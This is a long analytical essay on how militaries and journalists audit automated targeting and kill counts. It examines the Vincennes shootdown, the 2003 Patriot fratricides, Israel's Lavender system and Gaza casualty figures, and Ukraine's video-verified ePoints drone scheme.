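Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But he judged that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he received and the very little time he had during a gun battle. He found no negligence, and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near the fighting. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a dive had mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal", while Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision. Both had the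 same tapes, which could not record how Rogers had weighed one report against another.

Nobody faced disciplinary action, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Crist had endorsed an administrative censure of one person, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

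Evans argued that the inquiry had focused on the last five minutes and neglected why Rogers had so little time. The Vincennes had raced towards the gunboats for half an hour. Rogers received permission to fire on them at 9:41, but according to Evans the Aegis data showed that they turned towards his ship only at 9:42. The investigation report left that time out, and it became public when Crowe testified to Congress in 1992. The public version also omitted the ship's entry into Iranian waters, which Cox says the Navy had initially redacted. Crowe conceded to Congress that the tapes showed the crossing, timed to the second, but Rogers continued to deny that it had happened.

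Captain David Carlson, who had commanded the Sides, told Evans that the two ships together had enough information to prevent the shooting if they had processed it properly. He also criticised himself for not challenging the F-14 identification. TIME's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that Crowe angrily denied approving a cover-up. The omissions alone do not prove a cover-up, since militaries redact reports for many reasons. But they expose a weakness in the argument that machines have no motive to hide things, because the Navy controlled the machine's record and decided which parts the public could see.

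### A Tornado with a silent transponder

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its software classifies the objects the radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), the second of two British Tornados returning to their base in Kuwait began to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into what followed. Patriot's software classified targets partly by flight profile, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on many types from around the world. The inquiry thought these criteria much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent met them, and a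 symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

The battery then queried the track by IFF. Its equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted military signal, was working but got no reply. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler signal, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into this battery. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

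The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, puts the time between the classification and the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. That figure may include time before the crew had to decide, or the missile's flight time. Readers cannot reconcile the two figures without a published timeline from the battery's computers.

The inquiry had the Tornado's wreckage and accident data recorder, statements from British and American witnesses, and information shared by the US Army, which was running its own investigation. The published summary does not list any recording from the Patriot's computers among the evidence, though the investigators knew that the Mode 4 equipment had worked throughout the engagement.

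The inquiry could not establish why the Tornado had failed to reply. Ground staff had tested its IFF transponder before take-off, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. There was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches during the flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that triggered no cockpit warning. The inquiry reached this conclusion by elimination, and a continuous record of the transponder's power supply could have tested it directly.

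According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators concluded that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting, but it also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing codes and the battery's isolation, among other factors. The British account is more useful for preventing a repetition, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for that.

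### The F/A-18 and the missing data

Less is public about the second aircraft. In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18, as The Register (2004) reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its study of Patriot's performance in the war and kept the full report classified. The summary shows that Patriot had labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, but omits which measurements produced that label, whether the aircraft answered an IFF query, and how long the crew had to decide. In March 2004 the board was still hearing new assessments of the case.

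The board also considered a third incident, in which an American fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The board wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure" in the three cases. The public summary does not specify which data were missing.

The board could still identify system-wide weaknesses. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units were poor at sharing what they saw, so a battery could be largely on its own. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

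The board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in this war. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over the war. If it also caught all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the software was wrong once in 10,000 flights would trust any particular alarm far too much.

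The board had better evidence for Patriot's successes. Enough other sensors had observed eight of the nine missile engagements for the board to declare them successful, and it judged the ninth a probable success. It could confirm these results using data from outside the battery, without working out why the software had made each decision.

### The work behind each answer

The Vincennes case supports Arkin's claim on questions about what a machine measured. Further questioning would not have established the airliner's altitude as well as the tapes did. The Patriot cases support the claim less, because even a complete log of the Tornado engagement would have listed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. An investigator would have needed the wreckage or the flight plan to discover the error.

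The answers also took a lot of expert work. Fogarty needed specialists in radar, software and medicine to reconstruct one engagement in under four weeks. The British inquiry's summary appeared in May 2004, nearly 14 months after the Tornado's loss (Caplin, 2004). The Defense Science Board spent about ten months on Patriot, though it was also studying the system's wider performance and future. The work itself took less time than these dates suggest, because officials had to review the reports before releasing them. Even so, no military could give this kind of attention to thousands of engagements a day.

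People had chosen the criteria that Patriot used in 2003 to identify anti-radiation missiles, so the British inquiry could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. Newer weapons with software that learns to recognise targets from examples may contain no list of criteria for investigators to examine.

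## Lavender and the count of fighters killed in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel responded by bombing and invading Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army relied almost completely on a program called Lavender. The program, which had learned from examples, marked suspected members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as possible targets for air strikes. The investigation, for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, drew on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software.

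Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It proposed people as targets, an officer approved them, and other staff planned and carried out the strikes. The Lieber Institute also classes it as decision support, according to Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*. It still matters for auditing because a recorded human approval helps a reviewer only if the approver checked something. If officers accept whatever the software proposes, the reviewer has only the software's label, which nobody has checked, as with an autonomous weapon.

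### How people got onto the list

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers fed the program data about known members, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a score in such a system. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, as well as changing phones every few months and changing address often, which people fleeing bombs also do.

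The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describes the method as positive-unlabeled learning. Developers who use it start with confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and many people whose status is unknown. Without a set of confirmed civilians, they cannot directly count how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant.

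To turn Lavender's scores into a list, someone has to choose a threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that its length changed with the threshold. On days when the officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to propose police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

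The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied in April 2024 that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a program that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff set the threshold and that humans made the final decisions. The lecture does not show how the IDF used Lavender after October 2023, but it casts doubt on the IDF's claim that it did not use AI to predict who was a terrorist.

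The military's later description, quoted in The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, is that analysts may not treat someone as a target solely because they are in the database. This is easier to defend. The remaining dispute is about what else the analysts looked at.

### What the 90% figure measured

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

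If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. This is an estimate of mistaken names, not mistaken killings, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The sources also disagree about how long the army used the list this way. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said automatic approval began about two weeks into the war and the list of people to track grew for some time after that.

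Civilian deaths could have exceeded 3,700, because a strike on a correctly identified man could kill his family too. Two sources said the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. According to Diario TI's summary, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials found that the limit for planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October and fell to 10 on 5 November. The military says its directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

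An interviewee in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the army's acronym for collateral damage, gave a different error rate of 15%. He was talking about 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers, and one person can have several phones, so this may not be the same list as the one with 37,000 names. If the rate did apply to that list, 5,550 of the names would be wrong. The Times of Israel criticises the film for omitting most interviewees' roles and for not independently verifying many claims.

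A random sample of several hundred names can estimate an error rate to within about three percentage points, but only for the list it came from. Suppose analysts check a random sample from a list of 20,000 people and find 90% of the names correct. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom only 70% are militants. The longer list contains 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 mistakes, nearly double the 3,700 that the original error rate would suggest. Each change of threshold or definition therefore requires a new sample.

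### Checking intelligence against itself

Even for the original list, the 90% figure depends on how the checkers determined who belonged to Hamas. They couldn't easily ask people in Gaza, so they presumably consulted the army's intelligence files. Lavender had computed its scores from much the same intelligence.

In a hypothetical case, a militant gives his phone to his brother, but the army's files still list the number as the militant's. Lavender detects the phone's calls to other militants and marks its user as a militant. An analyst looks up the number, finds the militant's name beside it and approves the marking. The analyst's approval doesn't independently confirm the result, because Lavender and the analyst both relied on the same outdated entry.

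This kind of check is circular because it measures how often the software agrees with the files, not how often either is right. Suppose analysts check 100 people Lavender marked, and the files describe 90 of them as Hamas members. The analysts would report 90% accuracy. But if 15 of those 90 files are wrong and the other ten people are civilians, Lavender was right about 75 people. If all 90 files are right and five of the other ten people are members whom the files missed, it was right about 95.

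The checkers may also have used the same definition as the software. If the training data and the checkers both counted a civil defence worker as Hamas, marking him would have been scored as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than the one in the IDF's own statement, which defines a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group or someone taking a direct part in hostilities.

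The army has since acquired internal documents from Hamas and Islamic Jihad that list their members, so a more independent check may now be possible. Comparing Lavender's names with those documents would be a much better test, provided that nobody had used them to train Lavender.

### Twenty seconds per person

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. Because the armed wings have no women in their ranks, he mainly checked that the target was a man, which he could often tell from a voice. This could catch cases where a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not the mistake B. said was most common, in which the phone had been passed to a son, an older brother or some other man.

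Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in under three days. At 30 minutes each, the same list takes 18,500 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts. Even half an hour might be too little for the checks required in earlier wars, when an officer had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was at home.

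A large army could probably have found 50 analysts, but using them would have slowed the bombing. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and the pressure reportedly came from the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) quotes an Israeli newspaper account of a conversation two days into the war, in which the army's chief told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that it had struck 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved. Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November the army said it had struck 15,000 targets, or more than 400 a day.

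Some officers defended the speed. One told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that the army had to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was right that grief and anger can distort a soldier's judgment, but a program trained on an overly broad definition of Hamas will repeat that mistake even without those emotions.

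The IDF says its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently. In October 2026 it added that the intelligence staff interviewed in *NAZA* mostly knew only the early stages of a longer process (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). This is a reasonable objection to assuming a strike received only 20 seconds of human attention. But officers who later chose a bomb or estimated civilian harm would not necessarily have rechecked who the target was.

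B.'s pace may also have been unusual. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. If the army's software stored the times at which analysts opened and approved each file, those records would be better evidence of how long reviews took than written directives or one officer's memory.

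### After the bomb

Before a strike, officers needed an estimate of how many civilians were in the house. Abraham's sources said software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five people. To save time, nobody watched the house to check. One source recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were sheltering in it. The IDF says it uses various methods to make these estimates as accurate as possible. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

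In previous wars, intelligence staff did a battle damage assessment after a strike on a targeted person. They listened to relatives' phone calls, for example, to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this step for junior militants whom Lavender had marked. The air force reported whether the building had collapsed, and the officers moved on to the next target without knowing whether the last one had died or how many civilians had. Three sources knew of a house that the army had bombed when the target was not inside. In another case, the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, but two other families were still in the building.

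The military denies ignoring the results of its strikes. It says its assessments led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, according to Ben Kimon. Even 900 reviews would equal only 6% of the 15,000 targets that the army had struck by 10 November 2023, though it may have assessed many more strikes than it reviewed. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's article, puts the number of cases examined by August 2026 at about 150. That number and the military's "hundreds" may refer to different stages of review.

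The same summary also claims that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. This claim is more serious for an auditor because, if it is true, people whom Lavender had wrongly marked were counted as terrorists when they were killed. Checking Lavender against that count would not reveal any of those mistakes.

Assessments continued for senior targets, but they were not always precise. On 31 October 2023 the army bombed several buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill one Hamas commander. A former intelligence officer quoted in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, which summarises a report in the newspaper Haaretz, said the army had expected about 100 people to be killed or injured. He said he and his colleagues later put the number of dead alone at around 250, relying partly on figures from Hamas.

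### A database of named fighters

In August 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian published totals from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. According to +972's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the list came from the groups' own documents, which the journalists could not verify. In May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all.

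The army confirmed the database exists. Sources said that each death listed as certain had a specific piece of intelligence attached to the name, and that the army regarded the database as its only authoritative tally. A list of names, unlike a running total, lets staff spot a second report of the same man's death.

Israeli officials had usually given much higher figures in public.

| Date | Fighters reported killed | Who gave the figure |
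|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Over 10,000 | A senior security official, by implication |
| December 2023 | 7,860 | Military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | The army |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | The army |
| October 2024 | 14,000, "with high probability" | The army |
| November 2024 | Close to 20,000 | Netanyahu |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | The army's departing chief of staff |
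| June 2025 | 23,000 | A think tank citing military sources |

The number of people killed since a war began cannot fall, so each drop in the reported total must come from a correction, a different definition or a different method. A security source told +972 that before the army used the database, it relied largely on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. Its Southern Command had used an older database without names to estimate about 17,000 dead.

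Commanders' reports could be badly wrong. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but an officer who served in it said all but two were unarmed. The army said one division had killed 200 "terrorists", but Haaretz found that only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops joked that, according to one brigade's reports, the army had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in the area. As in Vietnam, officers had a reason to want high numbers. The commander of Unit 8200 circulated a daily "war dashboard" of fighters killed, and one source compared watching it to following a football match. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said that treating deaths as a measure of success had led officers to lie about them.

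### How many of the dead were civilians?

The journalists compared the database with the Gaza Health Ministry's total of about 53,000 dead in May 2025. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, so they subtracted:

(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83%.

Leaving out the probable deaths raises the result to 86%. Hamas's control of the ministry is a weak reason to doubt the total, since Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026, according to Ben Daniel.

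A larger weakness is that the subtraction counts everyone killed as a civilian unless the database lists them as a dead fighter. +972's own sources said the number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database omitted militants nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It may also omit recent recruits, and American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war. If the army stopped assessing strikes on junior militants, it may never have learned of some of their deaths, and most of the 8,900 were junior. The database also excludes Hamas mayors and ministers, whom Israel regards as legitimate targets, though +972 says targeting them violates international law.

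Other errors would raise the civilian share. Researchers have suggested that the ministry's total could be too low by tens of thousands. If the ministry missed 20,000 deaths and none of them were fighters, the civilian share would be about 88%.

Senior Israeli officers have estimated that two to three civilians died for each fighter, according to The Times of Israel, which implies a civilian share of 67% to 75%. For 75% to be correct in May 2025, about 4,350 dead fighters would have to be missing from the army's list of 8,900. For 67%, about 8,800 would have to be missing. A gap of 4,350 is plausible given the known omissions, but a gap of 8,800 would mean that about half of the fighters killed were missing from the army's best record. Netanyahu's claim in 2024 of roughly one civilian per fighter would require about 17,600 dead fighters to be missing.

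Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada that Israel had killed around 6,500 of their members, including political staff, by December 2024. This is close to the database's figure but supports it only modestly, because both groups may have wanted to understate their losses.

When first asked about the figures, in July 2025, the army described the count as a complex intelligence process and did not dispute the numbers. Three weeks later it asked to rephrase its reply and called the figures incorrect, without supplying others. It also said its counts drew on damage assessments after strikes, but Abraham's sources said it had stopped doing these assessments for junior targets.

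The journalists had obtained only totals, without the names or the intelligence behind each death, so they could not check any entry. An auditor with access could draw a sample of the 7,330 deaths recorded as certain and compare the names with hospital records, graves and relatives' accounts. The auditor could then match those names to Lavender's lists and the strike logs to begin identifying people the army had killed by mistake.

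## Ukraine's video-verified drone kills

The journalists who obtained the Israeli database could not see the evidence behind any single death in it. In its war with Russia, Ukraine collects video of the hits its drone crews claim. Units earn points, called ePoints, for each confirmed hit and spend them on drones and other equipment. The government introduced the scheme in August 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Online Killboard'*. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reported that about 95% of drone units had joined by April 2026.

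The scheme is in effect a very large wartime audit of kill claims. It tests whether reviewers can check, very quickly and from video alone, what a drone did. Human pilots fly most of the drones by remote control, so a person usually saw the target and chose to attack it. The scheme therefore cannot test whether reviewers can reconstruct a machine's choice of target.

### From a strike to a new drone

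The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* describes the video evidence for one claimed kill. In April 2026, an attack drone from the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit, dived at a Russian soldier in a field. Its camera showed him noticing the drone, throwing his hands above his head and starting to run before the picture cut out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, showed him lying motionless and zoomed in on his face. The newspaper could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

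The scheme requires at least two supporting videos per claim. A drone that sends no video can earn points only if another camera films the strike.

The unit uploads its evidence to DELTA, the military's shared digital map of the battlefield. Analysts in a Kyiv office block then examine the footage and decide how many points the unit gets. One analyst told the BBC, for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, that they sort results into "hit" and "destroyed". Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* that immobilising a tank earns 20 points and destroying one earns 40.

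The points appear in the unit's account on Brave1 Market, an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. An authorised member of the unit chooses a product, and the manufacturer delivers it in about ten days on average, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. These orders supplement the unit's ordinary supplies. In roughly the first three months of 2026, units ordered more than 181,000 items worth 14 billion hryvnias, or about $300 million.

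Officials change the point values as the war changes. The reward for a Russian soldier was once 2 points and later rose to 6. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reported that the government doubled the reward for killing or injuring a soldier in September 2025 because Russia was attacking with small groups on foot. The reward is now 12 points, or twice that if the target is a drone pilot. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

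In the Spartan Brigade's case, the two videos are strong evidence that a person was in the field and that the drone hit him, and fairly good evidence that he died. They also raise the question of whether the attack was legal, because the law of war forbids attacking a soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender. Raised hands can be a sign of surrender, but a man who runs may simply be panicking, which is how the newspaper described him. The analysts and officials who have explained the scheme to reporters talk about whether a drone hit its target and how badly, but have not described any check on whether the attack was legal. A military lawyer could use the same footage to check that, but someone would have to provide it.

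### Checking 6,600 hits a day

Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times. *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* (2026) reports 200,218 such hits in June 2026, an average of more than 6,600 a day. The table combines monthly hits from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) with casualties from UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026).

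| Month in 2026 | Verified hits on all targets | Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 105,800 | 29,572 |
| February | about 105,300 | 26,204 |
| March | about 157,200 | 33,989 |
| April | 160,729 | 33,961 |
| May | 181,128 | 30,548 |
| June | 200,218 | 27,072 |

Monthly hits nearly doubled between January and June, but casualties fell by 8%, so the rise in hits doesn't show that Ukraine was killing more soldiers. If each casualty counts as one hit, soldiers made up 28% of the hits in January and under 14% in June. The other hits were on targets including vehicles, weapons, shelters and Russian drones. By about 20 October, Ukrainian forces had reported shooting down 408,000 Russian drones that year, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026).

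The ministry's announcements of these totals give neither the number of analysts nor the share of claims they reject. A rough calculation can show whether the workload is manageable. If each hit in June came with two videos, and an analyst spent three minutes on each video, the work took

200,218 × 2 × 3 minutes ≈ 20,000 hours.

An analyst who works 22 seven-hour days a month puts in 154 hours, so the job would need about 130 full-time analysts, whom a country at war could find. This assumes three minutes per video. At ten minutes, the number rises to about 430. Analysts also spend time on claims they reject. If they rejected a quarter of the claims they received, they examined about 267,000 in June, which would take about 170 people at three minutes per video.

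Six minutes per hit would be 18 times the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer B. said he spent on each person Lavender marked, but far less than the week or so of work that NATO's team could give each pilot report from Kosovo. The Kyiv analysts have an easier job than NATO's team, because they can often watch the impact on video instead of looking for a wreck months later.

The rejection rate would be a particularly useful number to publish. A low rate could mean that crews are honest or that analysts are lenient. But a jump in the weeks after officials doubled the reward for hitting a soldier would suggest that crews had begun to send in weaker claims. If the number of claims jumped and the rejection rate did not, an auditor would want to check whether the analysts were keeping up.

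Since early 2026, units have reported drone flights in Mission Control, a module of DELTA, instead of on two paper forms. Crews entered 1.8 million mission results in September, many times the number of hits verified in any month up to June, so most entries presumably record reconnaissance, deliveries or misses. An auditor could compare the mission results with the hit claims to find discrepancies, such as a unit claiming ten hits with exploding drones on a day when it launched eight.

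Another part of DELTA, an AI platform called Avengers, detects tanks and other vehicles in live drone video. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, too many for people to watch closely. Officials describe Avengers as a way to find targets, and none of these accounts describes software that accepts or rejects a unit's claim. Analysts might use Avengers to find the relevant moment in a long video.

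An international company spent two months testing DELTA against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations, according to *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*. This suggests that outsiders would struggle to alter the records. The company did not check whether the analysts had judged the videos correctly.

The analysts are more independent than the officers who checked body counts in Vietnam, because they are based in Kyiv and do not belong to the unit making the claim. But they still work for a government that benefits from high totals. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister, now announces its results as defence minister. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said Ukraine is ready to share the relevant data with its partners, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffers record losses in March, Zelensky says*.

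### Casualties described as deaths

Officials and journalists have described the same number in different ways. For 2025, ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026) reported that the scheme's units had "eliminated" more than 240,000 occupiers. Military Times described nearly 240,000 strikes that targeted personnel, and the June report on DELTA described reports on enemy personnel. A strike aimed at soldiers can miss or hit two of them, so these descriptions could in principle refer to different totals. "Eliminated" also sounds like "killed", although units earn points for wounding soldiers too.

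The ministry's 2026 total has the same problem. The ministry says drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) specifies that the wounds were severe. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) uses the word "casualties", and UA.News has "killed or wounded". The difference matters because a lightly wounded soldier may be back at the front within weeks. Wounds are also hard to judge from an overhead camera. An analyst who sees a man crawl into trees after an explosion cannot know whether he will bleed to death or walk to a field hospital.

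Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that Ukraine's reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that it is unclear whether some of the wounded return to fight. Ukrainian commanders say that up to 70% of Russian casualties now die, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*. About 211,000 of the 302,000 would be dead if 70% died, and 151,000 if half did. The videos might narrow this range if analysts recorded deaths and wounds separately and published both.

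The total probably also leaves out some deaths. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says his pilots count only losses verified in DELTA and that the real toll is higher (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). But the verified total would be a minimum only if it contained no false or duplicate claims.

Journalists sometimes compare the video-verified count with that of the Ukrainian military's General Staff, which reported 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026. The ministry attributed 32,739 casualties to drones that month, and the Kyiv Independent concluded that drones had caused about 70% of the General Staff's total. However, the two counts may rest on different standards of proof. In March, Zelensky put verified casualties from artillery and all other weapons at only 1,363.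 If September was similar, about 12,000 of the losses the General Staff reported had no verified video, and the 70% figure depends on how reliable that part of the count is.

Suicides further complicate what counts as a kill. In March 2026 Fedorov proposed awarding 12 points for each video of a Russian soldier killing himself, according to UNN's *March could be a record month for the number of Russians eliminated* (2026). He said this mostly happened after a drone had wounded the soldier or while drones surrounded him. The drone may well have contributed to such a death without directly causing it. The unit could also count the same man twice if it had already claimed him as severely wounded.

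### Why the figures for March differ

Ukrainian officials first announced more than 35,300 Russian casualties for March 2026, but the ministry's later table lists 33,989. They published similar pairs of figures for April and May. Bereziuk's *Fedorov* reports the first announcements for March and April, and *Since start of year, Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy* (2026) reports the one for May.

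| Month in 2026 | First announced | Later table, drones only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 35,351 | 33,989 | 1,362 |
| April | 35,203 | 33,961 | 1,242 |
| May | 31,530 | 30,548 | 982 |

The ministry's later table showed a lower total for March because it left out casualties from artillery and other strikes, not because analysts had rechecked the videos and rejected more than a thousand claims. On 3 April, Zelensky had given a total of 35,351 casualties, with 33,988 from drones and 1,363 from artillery and other strikes. The table's drone figure differed from his by one.

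The same explanation probably applies to April and May, since the differences are of similar size. But the announcements for those months did not divide the casualties by weapon, so the differences could include some genuine corrections. The Washington Post mistakenly attributed the whole April total of more than 35,200 casualties to drones.

The reported number of targets hit in March also changed, for unknown reasons. Officials put it at over 151,200 in April, and the ministry put it at about 157,200 by July. Analysts may have approved another 6,000 claims after the first count, officials may have added a category of target, or somebody may have mistyped one of the numbers, which differ by a single digit. If officials had published a dated note of each correction, readers would know the reason.

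### Claiming the same tank twice

A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said that crews would attack an already disabled Russian vehicle to earn more points.

The second complaint is not always a sign of waste. If one crew immobilises a tank and another burns it an hour later, the second attack may be sensible because it stops Russian mechanics from towing the tank away and repairing it. A third crew that hits the burnt hull achieves nothing. An analyst could catch that third attack by comparing places and times, as with the duplicate claims in Kosovo, and this is easier when units report their results in one system.

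Soldiers are harder to tell apart than tanks because men hit in the same assault can look alike from above. If 2% of the 302,000 casualties were duplicates, the count would be about 6,000 too high. Disputes over credit do less harm to the total. If two units claim the same death and the analyst credits the wrong unit, the error affects the ranking of units but not the number of deaths.

The rankings matter to the units. Brave1 awarded 914,101 points in May, and the security service's special operations centre came first with 101,074. If that was May 2026, as the 12-point reward suggests, casualties made up 17% of the month's hits but earned at least 40% of the points. A false casualty claim therefore earns more points than most other false claims, and is harder to disprove than a false claim about a tank. Drone manufacturers also have an interest in the count because the government gives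 awards to those whose products killed the most Russians.

The public can follow part of the contest on a website that the Unmanned Systems Forces launched in July 2025. It lists confirmed results for twelve of their units and updates about every five minutes. Serhiy, a soldier in one of the drone units, told the Kyiv Independent that competition can push people to put scores ahead of sound tactics. He said that when infantry targets were worth few points, some pilots hesitated to attack soldiers and waited for heavier equipment.

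Fedorov treats this sensitivity to point values as a strength. He told the BBC that when officials change the values they can see motivation change, and that the scheme gives them good data for deciding how to use scarce resources. One soldier said the points helped his comrades replace the drones they lost, and another said they motivated exhausted men. These are reasonable arguments for using the scheme to direct and supply an army, but they don't address Dymytro's complaint, because the same rewards also give crews a reason to exaggerate their attacks.

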